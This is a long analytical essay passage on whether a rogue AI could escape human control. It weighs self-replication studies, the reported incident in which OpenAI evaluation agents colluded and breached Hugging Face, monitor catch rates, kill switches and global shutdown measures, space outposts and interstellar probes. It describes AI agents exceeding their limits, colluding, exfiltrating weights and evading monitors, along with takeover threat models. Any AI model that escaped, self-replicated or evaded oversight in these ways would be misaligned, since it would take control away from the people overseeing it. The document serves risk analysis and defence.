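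The institute thought the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests are simplified, and some simulate outside services such as payment processors. A real attempt would also need several steps to work in sequence without anyone noticing. If four steps each worked 60% of the time, all four would work 13% of the time. At 90% each, the figure would be 66%. An AI that could retry a failed step would do better, unless the failure alerted somebody.

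The AI Security Institute reasons that a model that can't do RepliBench's component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but that success on all of them doesn't guarantee that it can. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try to copy itself without instructions. At the time, the institute had no evidence of any model doing so spontaneously.

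Those results are now more than a year old. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports that models can break into other computers and copy themselves there, including in a chain of copies across widely separated places. It considers both AIs acting on their own and people releasing such an AI deliberately, and warns that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to release one. This is a serious advance on RepliBench, where models did poorly at the later stages. The paper does not establish how long the copies would last once people were looking for them.

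The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broader review published in February 2026, is more cautious. It found that models which showed such behaviour in laboratories usually failed in basic ways or got caught. For humans to lose control, an AI would have to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, which the report judged to be beyond the systems of the time. Its figures for replication skills came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both old by then.

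In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade. They based this on two studies with conflicting results, which covered models only up to mid-2025. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. Uuk and colleagues also note that the most realistic tests may be ones no responsible researcher would run. Releasing a capable AI onto the internet to see whether it survives would be such a test, so proof that an AI can hide there may come only from an accident.

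### Whether people would notice in time

Something close to such an accident happened in July 2026. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

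Nine days passed between the start of the attack and the discovery of who was behind it. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These findings are hard to reconcile with February's picture of models that fail in basic ways.

The incident shows much less about whether a rogue AI could persist. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, which didn't require a lasting hiding place. A laboratory can also stop agents in its own evaluation by ending the evaluation, but it has no such control over a copy running on somebody else's computers.

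OpenAI has since changed its monitoring, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI designed the system after the incident and knew what to look for. If an AI with a fast link needs only 13 minutes to send its weights, it could also finish before staff have to pause it.

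Anthropic's results suggest that a monitor can miss many attacks. Axios reports that the company tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. A single check would therefore have caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average. The headline figure of 50% counts every attack the monitoring caught at least once in ten tries, but a real attack may allow only one try.

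These tools work where a company can see what its AI is doing or controls the accounts it uses. Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials the agents rely on. A copy of an AI with its own weights and computers would be beyond the reach of these tools, so the monitors have to work before the AI gets out.

A participant in a Washington wargame based on the scenario *AI 2027* recalls that the AI in the game very obviously went rogue. The players, who included former government officials, got countries to shut it down and unplug the servers. But this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would find some way to regain power, so they had lost. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have helped them find it.

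This is one person's memory of a game, and the result depended on how clever the players thought the AI would be. They didn't have to explain how an AI on a few computers would rebuild its position. Still, the delay is believable. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes more formal exercises that RAND has run about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A pressing need in those exercises was to establish who or what was responsible. In the real attack, which involved OpenAI's own agents, the company took a week to do that after the attack had ended.

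### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Once copies were running in many countries, closing one company's data centres would not be enough. Vermeer examines three measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes that the AI has spread or is about to, that it threatens an imminent catastrophe, and that it can keep running without human maintainers. The last assumption makes it far more capable than a copy that relies on unsuspecting technicians. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but thinks they would be better whenever people knew which sites to target.

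The most destructive of the three is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a burst of radio energy that creates voltages in wires and circuits below:

voltage = field strength × length of the conductor

At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a 1 cm antenna picks up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small electronic parts connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be at least as well shielded. Only setting off a real pulse would show how much equipment would fail.

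The strongest part of the pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, the United States would need about 150 explosions, with pauses between them while the atmosphere recovered. The explosions would wreck power grids that people need to stay alive and to fight whatever remained of the AI, which might have shielded robots or stored backups. They would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond in kind. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for using this weapon could ever hold at once.

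His second measure, shutting down the internet, would stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, though its copies would keep running. He considers three ways to do it.

One option is to get the largest network operators to withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks. Nearly all of them would have to act together, and most are probably outside the United States. Another option is to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This looks easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But most lookups would keep working for about a day, because many networks keep their own copies of the records. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist for people's convenience.

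The last option is to disconnect the cables and the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private connections and satellite links would survive. A fleet such as Starmind could then become much more valuable to an AI whose copies had lost their cable connections.

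Any of these would harm people immediately, because financial systems, traffic control, public safety and the equipment that runs power and water networks all use the internet. Each would also hinder the people trying to track down the remaining copies, who would have to organise the search some other way.

Specialised AI tools, Vermeer's third measure, would do the least damage if they worked. One type, which his colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the computers that the rogue AI was using and waste their processing power. Another type would find and delete copies of the AI. This second type might need as much freedom to act as the rogue AI has, in which case people could lose control of it too. Restrictions that kept it safe might also make it lose to the rogue AI. But its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have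 only the computers it could take over.

Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but still very speculative. He also outlines a way to combine all three: the AI tools hunt first, an internet shutdown contains what they missed, and the pulse is a last resort. This order makes sense because the tools would need a working internet to reach their targets.

He concludes that no existing tool would work reliably, so governments should plan a joint response and put most of their effort into prevention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends better protection for model weights, which helps with prevention because an AI whose weights never leave the laboratory cannot hide elsewhere.

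### The three places compared

Vermeer's measures would do little to an outpost on the Moon or an asteroid beyond cutting some of its contacts on Earth. Weapons that could reach an asteroid would be useless against a few servers in an unknown building. The table compares the three options for an AI that no government or company is deliberately helping. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

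| | Hidden copies on Earth | Satellites in Earth orbit | Distant outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | Low: about $350,000 a year to rent computers for one copy | High to launch, with about $9 million of chips in one satellite; low if the AI takes over a fleet | Very high: perhaps 100 tonnes of machines, plus chips |
| Visibility | Low when idle, higher as the AI earns and spends | High: radar and telescopes can follow every satellite | High at launch, then low if the outpost stays small and is on an asteroid |
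| Dependence on humans | High, but they may not know they are helping | High: people build and launch the replacements | High until the outpost can replace its own parts, including chips |
| Ease of destruction | Easy for a known copy, very hard for all of them | Easy for one satellite, slow and expensive for a fleet | Hard: days to reach the Moon, months or years to reach an asteroid |
| Collateral damage | Slight for one server, enormous for a worldwide measure | Slight if people cut its links, severe with missiles or nuclear weapons | Slight, unless the AI retaliates |
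| Capacity to grow | Large and fast while nobody notices | Small without new launches | Slow at first, but eventually the largest |

Hiding on Earth costs less to start and allows faster early growth, because Earth already has industry. Orbit does badly on nearly every count, and its main attraction is that companies may put the computers there themselves. The distant outpost is the best option only in its later stages, which no AI could count on reaching.

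The clearest difference between hiding on Earth and hiding in deep space is the collateral damage an attack would cause. An AI on Earth runs among systems people need, which protects it because any attack broad enough to remove every copy would also hurt the attackers. In space, the AI's protection would be distance. People could bomb an asteroid without cutting power to hospitals, but they would need to know which asteroid to hit and have a weapon that could reach it.

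Better searching would quickly weaken the protection an AI gets from hiding on Earth. If people could identify a copy precisely, they could delete it without touching anything else on the server, so its surroundings would no longer protect it. Distance would still slow a weapon aimed at an outpost in space, even if everyone knew where the outpost was. But an outpost that couldn't make its own chips would eventually fail as they wore out, even if no one attacked it, while a hidden copy on Earth could last as long as people kept buying new computers.

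One proposal would threaten both hiding on Earth and leaving it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested in 2024 that AI chips should work only with a valid licence, according to Axios. A hidden copy would then have trouble finding chips it could use. If licences had to be renewed from Earth, people could also disable an outpost's chips by letting their licences expire, without launching anything. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need strengthening against an attacker as capable as a rogue AI. The countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to use it, and chips already sold without it would keep working.

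A narrow faction would have less reason to hide its AI. It could run the system openly in data centres that also served banks and hospitals, so anyone attacking those data centres would have to accept harming the public.

A rogue AI could try both to hide on Earth and to leave it, since making a copy of itself takes few resources. But unless people had already put computers in space, it would first have to hide on Earth long enough to arrange a launch, and the buying, hiring and building involved would make it easier to find.

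## Whether self-replicating interstellar probes could be stopped

An AI that reached another star would be out of range of every weapon people have, but it also couldn't be resupplied. To keep running after its chips failed, it would have to make new computers from whatever it found there. The usual proposal is a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. In principle, a single launch could put copies of the AI around many stars.

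### From von Neumann's machines to a starship

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. The machine needs a full description of itself, and that description seems to need a description of its own, without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the same instructions twice. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes one of von Neumann's models, in which the machine is a box of 80 by 400 squares on a grid. A tail of 150,000 squares holds coded instructions for a box without a tail. The box follows the instructions to build a second box, then copies the tail square by square, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy to the new box.

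The model assumes a supply of ready-made parts, but a probe would have to start from rock. Freitas and Merkle credit Michael Arbib with first suggesting self-replicating probes in the scientific literature, in 1974. Freitas then estimated how much such a probe would weigh and how long it would take to copy itself. He started from Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered flight past Barnard's Star, six light-years away, and enlarged it so it could stop there.

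| Step | Freitas's design | Nearest thing anyone has done |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | A 10.7-million-tonne fusion rocket reaches 12% of light speed in 4 years | Voyager 1 is leaving the Solar System at 0.006% of light speed |
| Cruise | 43 years | The Voyagers' simple computers have lasted longer |
| Braking | Two smaller rocket stages fire for 4 years | Nothing at interstellar speed |
| Mining | A 443-tonne seed lands on a moon of a giant planet, and balloons collect fusion fuel from the planet's air | Robots have brought back about 4 kg of rock and dust from the Moon and asteroids |
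| Copying | The seed grows into a 346,000-tonne factory in 500 years, which builds a new probe in another 500 | No machine has copied itself from raw materials |
| Relaunch | The new probe leaves for another star | Nothing |

The factory saves time. If the seed built a new probe with only the machines it had brought, the job would take 390,000 years. By making more machines first, it would double its mass about every 52 years.

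Electronics nearly made the design unworkable, because making the factory's computers at a steady rate would have required 709 tonnes of machines, more than the whole seed weighed. Freitas solved this by having some robots spend 267 years making more robots, which would then switch to making electronics. He allotted only about 30 tonnes of the factory to growing pure crystals and preparing wafers, which looks very optimistic now that one lithography machine weighs 150 tonnes.

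### Thirty grams or 500 tonnes

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked whether a civilisation could settle other galaxies. They treated Freitas's 500-tonne design as an upper limit for the replicator, the part that lands and copies itself, but chose 30 grams for their main estimate. They used the acorn as a guide, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns.

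At a density that researchers have demonstrated with DNA, an AI with a trillion one-byte weights would fit in about 13 billionths of a gram. The obstacle is that nobody knows how to make a 30-gram machine that could turn an asteroid into a chip factory. An acorn can grow into a tree, but it does so in soil and air on a planet full of life.

In their plan, electromagnetic guns or lasers would launch the probes, so each probe would carry fuel only for braking.

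| Braking method | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Energy of motion per probe | Time for the Sun's power to launch every probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.9 × 10²⁰ J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 9.0 × 10²⁰ J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ J | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 24 minutes |

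Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them. The paper gives an energy for each of these probes that is ten times what its total for all of them implies.

The six hours in the title of Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in Six Hours" are the time a finished swarm of solar collectors would need to power the launch of 1.5 billion fusion probes, two for each of 762 million galaxies. Building the swarm would first take 31 years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers waste half of that. If each replicator weighed 500 tonnes, powering the launches would take 11,400 years instead of six hours.

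An AI that only wanted to get away could choose a nearby star and travel more slowly, which would make braking much easier. The relativistic rocket equation gives

launch mass ÷ arriving mass = e^(artanh(v ÷ c) ÷ (u ÷ c))

where v is the cruising speed, u the exhaust speed and c the speed of light. Artanh is a standard function that stays close to v ÷ c at low speeds and climbs steeply near the speed of light. Using Armstrong and Sandberg's exhaust speeds of 4% of light speed for fission and 8.4% for fusion:

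| Cruising speed | Time to the nearest star | Launch mass per tonne that arrives, fission | Launch mass per tonne that arrives, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 42 years | 13 tonnes | 3.3 tonnes |
| 20% | 21 years | 165 tonnes | 11 tonnes |
| 50% | 8.4 years | 1 million tonnes | 670 tonnes |
| 80% | 5.3 years | 1 trillion tonnes | 450,000 tonnes |

For a trip at 10% of light speed, Freitas's seed and its fission rocket would weigh about 5,500 tonnes at launch. A launcher that wasted half its energy would use as much as humanity now uses in eight years. An AI with that much energy to spare would have little reason to flee. A 30-gram replicator would weigh less than 400 grams with its fuel, and a one-gigawatt power station could supply the launch energy in four days. If such a replicator existed, a small outpost might be able to launch it.

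A gun that accelerated the probe at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would still need a barrel 4.6 million km long to bring it to 10% of light speed. Lasers or particle beams would not need a barrel, but nobody has used either to propel a spacecraft.

### Braking, dust and old computers

Braking looks like the hardest part of the flight. The probe has to carry the rocket for decades and then run it for years without a serious fault. Braking from high speed is also sensitive to small losses in performance. If the fission rocket's exhaust were 10% slower, a probe braking from half the speed of light would need more than four times as much mass at launch.

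The fission rocket is also unlikely to keep burning its fuel until only 30 grams remain, because a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction. A magnetic sail, a large loop of superconducting wire that pushes against thin gas and magnetic fields, might slow a probe without fuel, but nobody has tested one in space. Armstrong and Sandberg left it out to keep their estimate conservative.

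Dust is a danger throughout the cruise. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is

probes = e^(distance × frontal area × dangerous grains per unit volume)

At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that sending 31 probes per galaxy would be enough to allow for such collisions, and they round this up to 40. With ten times as much dust, their formula gives about 700 trillion probes per galaxy. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their plan.

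They also assume that each probe can fold up to expose only one square centimetre to the dust. That is easy to picture for a 1 kg probe, but a 35-tonne fission probe that thin would be about 18 km long even if it were solid uranium. A thicker probe would need shielding or many more companions. A flight to a nearby star is far shorter than one between galaxies, though it passes through dustier space.

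On arrival, the AI would depend on computers that had spent decades in cosmic radiation. The 2022 editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* notes that Matloff considers the endurance of interstellar craft, including the stability of their memory, an unresolved problem. These old computers would then have to direct the building of a chip industry. Borgue and Hein's small probe carries chips from Earth, so it avoids this step until they run out.

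### Chasing a probe

If a probe did get away, people could send something faster after it. Measured from the probe's launch, the pursuer catches up after

time = head start × pursuer's speed ÷ (pursuer's speed − probe's speed)

| Probe's speed | Pursuer's speed | Head start | Pursuer catches up | A radio order sent when the pursuer leaves reaches the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 20% | 20 years | After 40 years, 4 light-years out | After 22 years |
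| 50% | 60% | 10 years | After 60 years, 30 light-years out | After 20 years |

In the first case, the pursuer catches the probe just before it would reach the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away. With a head start of more than 21 years, the probe would get there first. In the second case, a probe heading for that star would arrive after 8.4 years, before the pursuer had left. The chase would last 60 years only if the probe were going somewhere more than 30 light-years away.

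The pursuer wouldn't need to carry a bomb, because at a relative speed of 10% of light speed, one gram would hit with the energy of about 110 tonnes of TNT. It also wouldn't need to brake, so it could be much lighter than the probe.

Finding the probe would be far harder than destroying it. An error of one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) in its course would put it more than 180 million km from its expected position at a distance of 4 light-years. If the probe changed its sideways speed by 1 km/s and coasted for 20 years, it would end up about 630 million km off course. A pursuer that spotted the probe from a million kilometres away would have 33 seconds to steer into it. The pursuer would have to do this without help from Earth, because a signal would take eight years to travel there and back.

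A radio order to stop travels at the speed of light, so it will always overtake a probe. But the probe will stop only if it was built to obey, and a rogue AI could leave out the receiver. People could count on the order only if they had built the probe, nobody had changed its software, and they still knew where to point the antenna.

### After the first copy

People could also send a guard to the destination, and it would not have to arrive before the probe. To prevent the first copy from leaving, the guard must set out within

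time available = probe's flight time + copying time − guard's flight time

Suppose the probe flies to the nearest star at 10% of light speed and the guard at 20%. If the probe takes 1,000 years to copy itself, as in Freitas's design, people have 1,021 years to send the guard. If it takes ten years, they have 31. Copying speed can therefore matter more than flight speed. The guard would also have to brake, locate the AI's machines around an unfamiliar star and defeat whatever they had built by then. It might need a capable AI of its own, which people would have to trust for decades.

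Once copies start leaving, stopping the original would not stop the others. Freitas thought one factory might last 5,000 years and launch nine probes. If each of them did the same, the third generation would contain 729. Unless a guard was already nearby, a copy leaving a star 20 light-years away would also have a head start of at least 20 years, because light from its launch would take that long to reach Earth.

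Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a group that wanted to prevent every escape would have to get everywhere first, by sending what they call "police probes" across most of the reachable universe. They add that a fast enough probe aimed at a distant enough galaxy could never be caught, because the expansion of space would carry its destination out of the pursuers' reach. The police probes would also be self-replicating, and their owners would need to be sure that none of them went rogue.

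### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

If such probes are possible, another species might already have built them. Tipler (1980), a mathematical physicist, argued that the absence of alien spacecraft here means no other intelligent species exists. According to Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*, he thought a species with self-replicating probes could explore the whole galaxy in about 300 million years. The galaxy is more than 30 times as old as that. Only one species would have had to try, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) points out.

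Tipler repeated the argument in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981), and Physics Today printed the replies in March 1982 under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. The astronomer Frank Drake objected that something can be possible without being inevitable. He estimated that a probe travelling at 10% of light speed would have 10²¹ joules of energy, and that launching it would take ten times as much, about a century of American energy production. He thought any society would have better uses for that energy, such as improving its own planet. Jonathan Katz, another correspondent, found no evidence that anyone could ever build a machine that turned "rocks into rockets".

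Drake's energy figure implies a vehicle of about 2,200 tonnes, so a much smaller replicator would answer most of his objection about energy, but it would not answer Katz's objection.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that self-reproducing probes were too much like viruses for anyone sensible to build, according to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*. The probes would spread unchecked, endangering their makers and every species they met. A prudent civilisation would therefore suppress the technology, so the absence of visible probes would not show that humanity was alone.

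Prudence explains the silence only if every civilisation remains prudent for millions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg make that harder to believe by including other galaxies. Even at half the speed of light, probes launched two billion years ago could have reached Earth from more than 2.5 million of them. A rogue AI would also be an exception, since its makers' prudence would not bind it. Still, it might share Sagan and Newman's worry, because copies it could no longer supervise might become its rivals.

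Ellery thinks the debate had no clear winner. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he argues that people are close to building such machines, so any technologically capable species should have built them too, yet there is no evidence that one has.

How much the absence of visible alien probes lowers the chance of an AI's escape depends on how common other civilisations are. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that such probes are possible. If civilisations are common, and the chance of seeing no probes would be only 1% if they were possible, seeing none cuts the estimate to 1%. If humanity may well be the first civilisation, and that chance is 50%, the estimate falls only to 33%. If humanity is certainly the first, it stays at 50%.

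Astronomers have not searched the Solar System closely enough to rule out a small, inactive probe on an asteroid, and they would probably miss a single swarm of energy collectors in a distant galaxy. They can say with more confidence that nobody has visibly rebuilt the Solar System. Armstrong and Sandberg think humanity's survival also counts against the existence of probes that hunt down young civilisations, because placing such probes everywhere would take few resources.

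### Limits on copying

Ellery answers Sagan's fear by proposing to limit how often a machine can replicate. He models this on the Hayflick limit, the finding that normal human cells divide only about 50 times. A probe could carry a counter that drops by one whenever it makes a copy, and pass the lower number to the copy. At zero, the machine would keep working but make no more copies.

The main technical objection is that copying errors would eventually disable the counter in some probe, whose descendants would keep multiplying after all the others had stopped. In a letter to Physics Today, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj make the related argument that the codes probes use to recognise one another would break down, and the probes would then start dismantling each other for parts. The Nadjs argue that perfect copying would take infinite energy. That may be true, but errors only need to be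 rare enough for the number of copies a probe makes.

Freitas's probe would carry six copies of its 9 trillion bits of instructions. The factory would compare two copies and consult a third if they disagreed. Suppose, for illustration, that one bit in a million has flipped in each copy since the last replication. A majority vote among three copies would give the wrong value for a given bit about 3 times in a trillion, and a vote among five about once in 100 quadrillion.

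If the counter and the software that enforces it take up a million bits, and every probe makes two copies, the expected number of damaged counters is:

| Generations allowed | Total copies made | Damaged counters, three-way vote | Damaged counters, five-way vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.00000002 |
| 30 | About 2 billion | 6,400 | 0.02 |

A random error in a probe's counter is more likely to stop the software than to make it ignore the limit, so random errors look manageable if the limit is low and the probe has enough backups. Freitas reached a similar view about evolution. He used the mutation rate of living things to estimate that significant change would take a billion years, a hundred times as long as exploring the galaxy. But if pairs of probes compared and mixed their instructions, as parents' genes mix, the change might take only one to ten million years.

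Deliberate changes are a much bigger threat to the limit. Freitas suggested that probes might compare and edit their memories "consciously", and a probe run by a capable AI could remove a counter the same way. A physical limit would be safer. If people built a probe that could not make computer chips and supplied it with enough for ten copies, neither a copying error nor a deliberate edit could give it more unless the AI first worked out how to make them.

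Limits of either sort would help mainly with probes that people had built for exploration and an AI later took over. A rogue AI that designed its own probe could leave the limits out.

### What the probe would preserve

A probe would give an AI almost no power over Earth. An order sent from the nearest star would take 4.2 years to arrive, too slow to run a company or fight a war. The AI could threaten to send back a weapon, which at 10% of light speed would strike with the energy of about 110 megatons of TNT per tonne of its mass. But the AI would first have to build a launcher at the other star, and the weapon would then take another 42 years to arrive. Leaders facing an AI on Earth would have more urgent threats, and they would have no way of knowing whether the probe still worked.

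The probe might be more useful to an AI whose goals had nothing to do with Earth. An AI that wanted as many computers or solar collectors as possible could get them around another star, provided that the probe could copy itself and its copies kept the same goals. Success there would do nothing for an AI that wanted to govern people or finish a task for its owners.

Survival alone would require less than self-replication. A silent probe that never braked, mined or copied anything could preserve the AI's weights, though it couldn't run them. Whether an AI would care about that kind of survival depends on its goals, and a narrow faction probably wouldn't.

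## When an escape to space would become irreversible

Whether an escape is irreversible depends on what people can still do about it, which is only partly determined by how far the AI has travelled. People could probably never recover a silent probe that had carried an AI's weights out of the Solar System, yet they might still be in full control of Earth. An AI that never launched anything might already have left them no way to stop it.

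### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thinks this could happen years before an AI governs anyone, and in his examples it happens before any AI has attacked anyone. In one, a laboratory still has its superhuman AI contained, but nobody knows how to give such a system acceptable goals, and competitors are about to release their own. In another, weaker AIs earn so much money that nobody can win the political fight to slow their development. In a third, AI persuasion tools divide the public so badly that governments won't take the danger seriously.

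With an outpost, travel time makes the gap longer:

last date to notice = date when the outpost is too widespread to destroy − time to identify it − time to prepare and fly

Suppose that by year 10 an outpost in the main asteroid belt will be too widespread to destroy. If governments need six months to agree on who is responsible, a year to prepare a strike and 18 months for the flight, they have to notice the outpost by year 7. If its equipment doubles every year, it will then have only an eighth as much as in year 10, and it may look like an ordinary mine. The six months could be optimistic, since establishing responsibility was already a pressing need in the exercises of Smith and colleagues.

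The date also depends on who is acting. A country with a weapon ready could wait until year 8, while one without rockets could never act alone. Kokotajlo allows that influence may fade over several years, so a single date is a simplification. For an outpost, the date that matters is when humans can no longer regain control.

A comment on *AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still turn the AI off but governments no longer have the will to do it. The commenter objects that political will comes and goes, so losing it is hardly irreversible. The objection is fair for a fleet such as Starmind, because one serious accident could change voters' minds. But the equipment keeps changing while governments hesitate, and an embargo will no longer work if they act only after the outpost can make its own chips.

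### Losing one system and losing control in general

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Using this definition, the paper separates losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to influence the world. It points out that people often assume the first leads to the second without explaining how.

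One of their examples is the Titanic, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. If only four had flooded, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but kept the ship. Similarly, if every Starmind satellite stopped obeying SpaceX, the company would lose its fleet, but people would still have their governments, factories and rockets. The loss of control would become general only if it spread beyond the fleet, for example if the AI used the satellites to help copies on the ground take over power grids and weapons factories.

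People can also lose control without the AI gaining it. An AI that destroyed communications and power networks might be unable to run anything itself, but governments would also struggle to achieve their goals.

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether it has to be permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the definition in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers doesn't imply permanence, while the one in the International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The playbook proposes three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible,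 as in human extinction.

A rogue fleet in Earth orbit would probably be a bounded loss. An outpost that nobody could stop but that left people alone would fit none of the three categories, because it would be permanent without being severe. It would still be dangerous, since the AI could turn hostile later and people could not prevent that.

### Four thresholds

An escape becomes harder to reverse as it crosses four thresholds. Only the departure of copies from the Solar System is close to final.

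| Threshold | How the AI might cross it | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| People can no longer remove the AI from Earth | Its copies run on more computers than people can find or afford to shut down | Better ways to find copies |
| The outpost no longer needs Earth | It can replace everything that wears out | Loss of an essential machine or mine |
| People can no longer destroy the outpost | It has too many sites, or people can't find them | Better telescopes and more weapons |
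| Copies have left the Solar System | A probe departs and nobody can catch it | Practically nothing, unless the copies fail |

Whether people remove an AI from Earth depends partly on how much harm they will accept. They might be able to shut down much of the internet but decide against it because of the harm. They might also go ahead and fail, since Vermeer found no existing tool that would work reliably.

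An outpost can in effect stop needing Earth before it makes all its own parts. An embargo works only if the outpost's supplies run out before it can make replacements. If it has a 20-year supply of chips and needs 15 years to build a working chip factory, an embargo is already too late when the last shipment lands, though observers on Earth would see nothing change that day.

The thresholds can come in different orders, which leave people with different options.

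| What happens first | Possible cause | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| People can no longer remove the AI from Earth | Hidden copies spread before any launch | Inspect cargo and stop the seed from leaving |
| The outpost no longer needs Earth | A company builds a self-sufficient factory, and its AI later stops obeying | Destroy the factory and secure the computers on Earth |
| People can no longer destroy the outpost | The AI scatters small sites across many asteroids but still imports chips | Stop deliveries and wait |
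| Copies leave the Solar System | Somebody launches a small, silent probe | Remove the AI from everywhere else, then decide whether to send a guard after the probe |

A rogue AI would probably hide copies of itself on Earth before it established itself in space, because AI models can already copy themselves to other computers in tests, while nobody has built a self-sufficient factory even on the ground. It could also launch a silent probe early, but that probe would matter much less than a later one that could build computers on arrival.

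People can wait for an AI's outpost to fail as long as it depends on imports, but once it is self-sufficient, waiting helps the AI, and people have to attack while they still can.

People could easily misjudge whether an outpost still depended on Earth. Telescopes can measure its heat but can't show where the chips inside were made. A government that wrongly thought the outpost was independent might attack when an embargo would have been enough, and the attack could provoke retaliation. If the government instead wrongly expected the chips to run out, it might wait and give the AI the decades it needed.

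### A reserve for an AI that loses on Earth

If an AI has already won on Earth, a refuge in space adds little to its power over people. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes defeat as everyone being in a position to be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. People in that position would have no rockets to attack an outpost with, and the AI could build in space at any time. An outpost might still protect the AI from a rival AI or a natural disaster, but humans would already have passed the point of no return on Earth.

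An escape to space matters more if people could still defeat the AI on Earth. They might delete every copy of it there, rebuild their data centres and think they were safe, while an outpost in space kept growing. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a version of this in which an AI that is rogue, or that serves a bad actor, escapes into space, builds up its resources, and then attacks with a huge asteroid or a laser beam wider than Earth. People and the AIs defending them have stayed on Earth and can neither stop the attack nor recover from it.

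To produce a beam that wide and as bright as sunlight, the laser would need nearly 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses. An outpost running on 1 gigawatt would have to double its power supply about 27 times to reach that level, which would take 27 years at one doubling a year, and people could detect its heat from the start. Diverting an asteroid would take far less power, so that is the more plausible threat.

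The scenario also assumes that the winners stay out of space for all that time. The post concludes that defenders may have to colonise space themselves. This would make a rogue outpost easier to find and attack, but it would also put more AI computers and factories beyond Earth, some of which could go rogue too.

### What the reserve adds to the risk

A simple calculation shows how much a reserve could matter. Suppose a rogue AI has seized control of Earth, and people have a 30% chance of taking it back. Suppose also that if they do, there is a 10% chance that an outpost survives and eventually makes their loss permanent. Then

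added risk = chance of regaining Earth × chance that the outpost survives = 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

The outpost raises the total risk of permanent loss by 3 percentage points, from 70% to 73%. These numbers are invented, but they show which assumptions matter. The table gives the added risk in percentage points.

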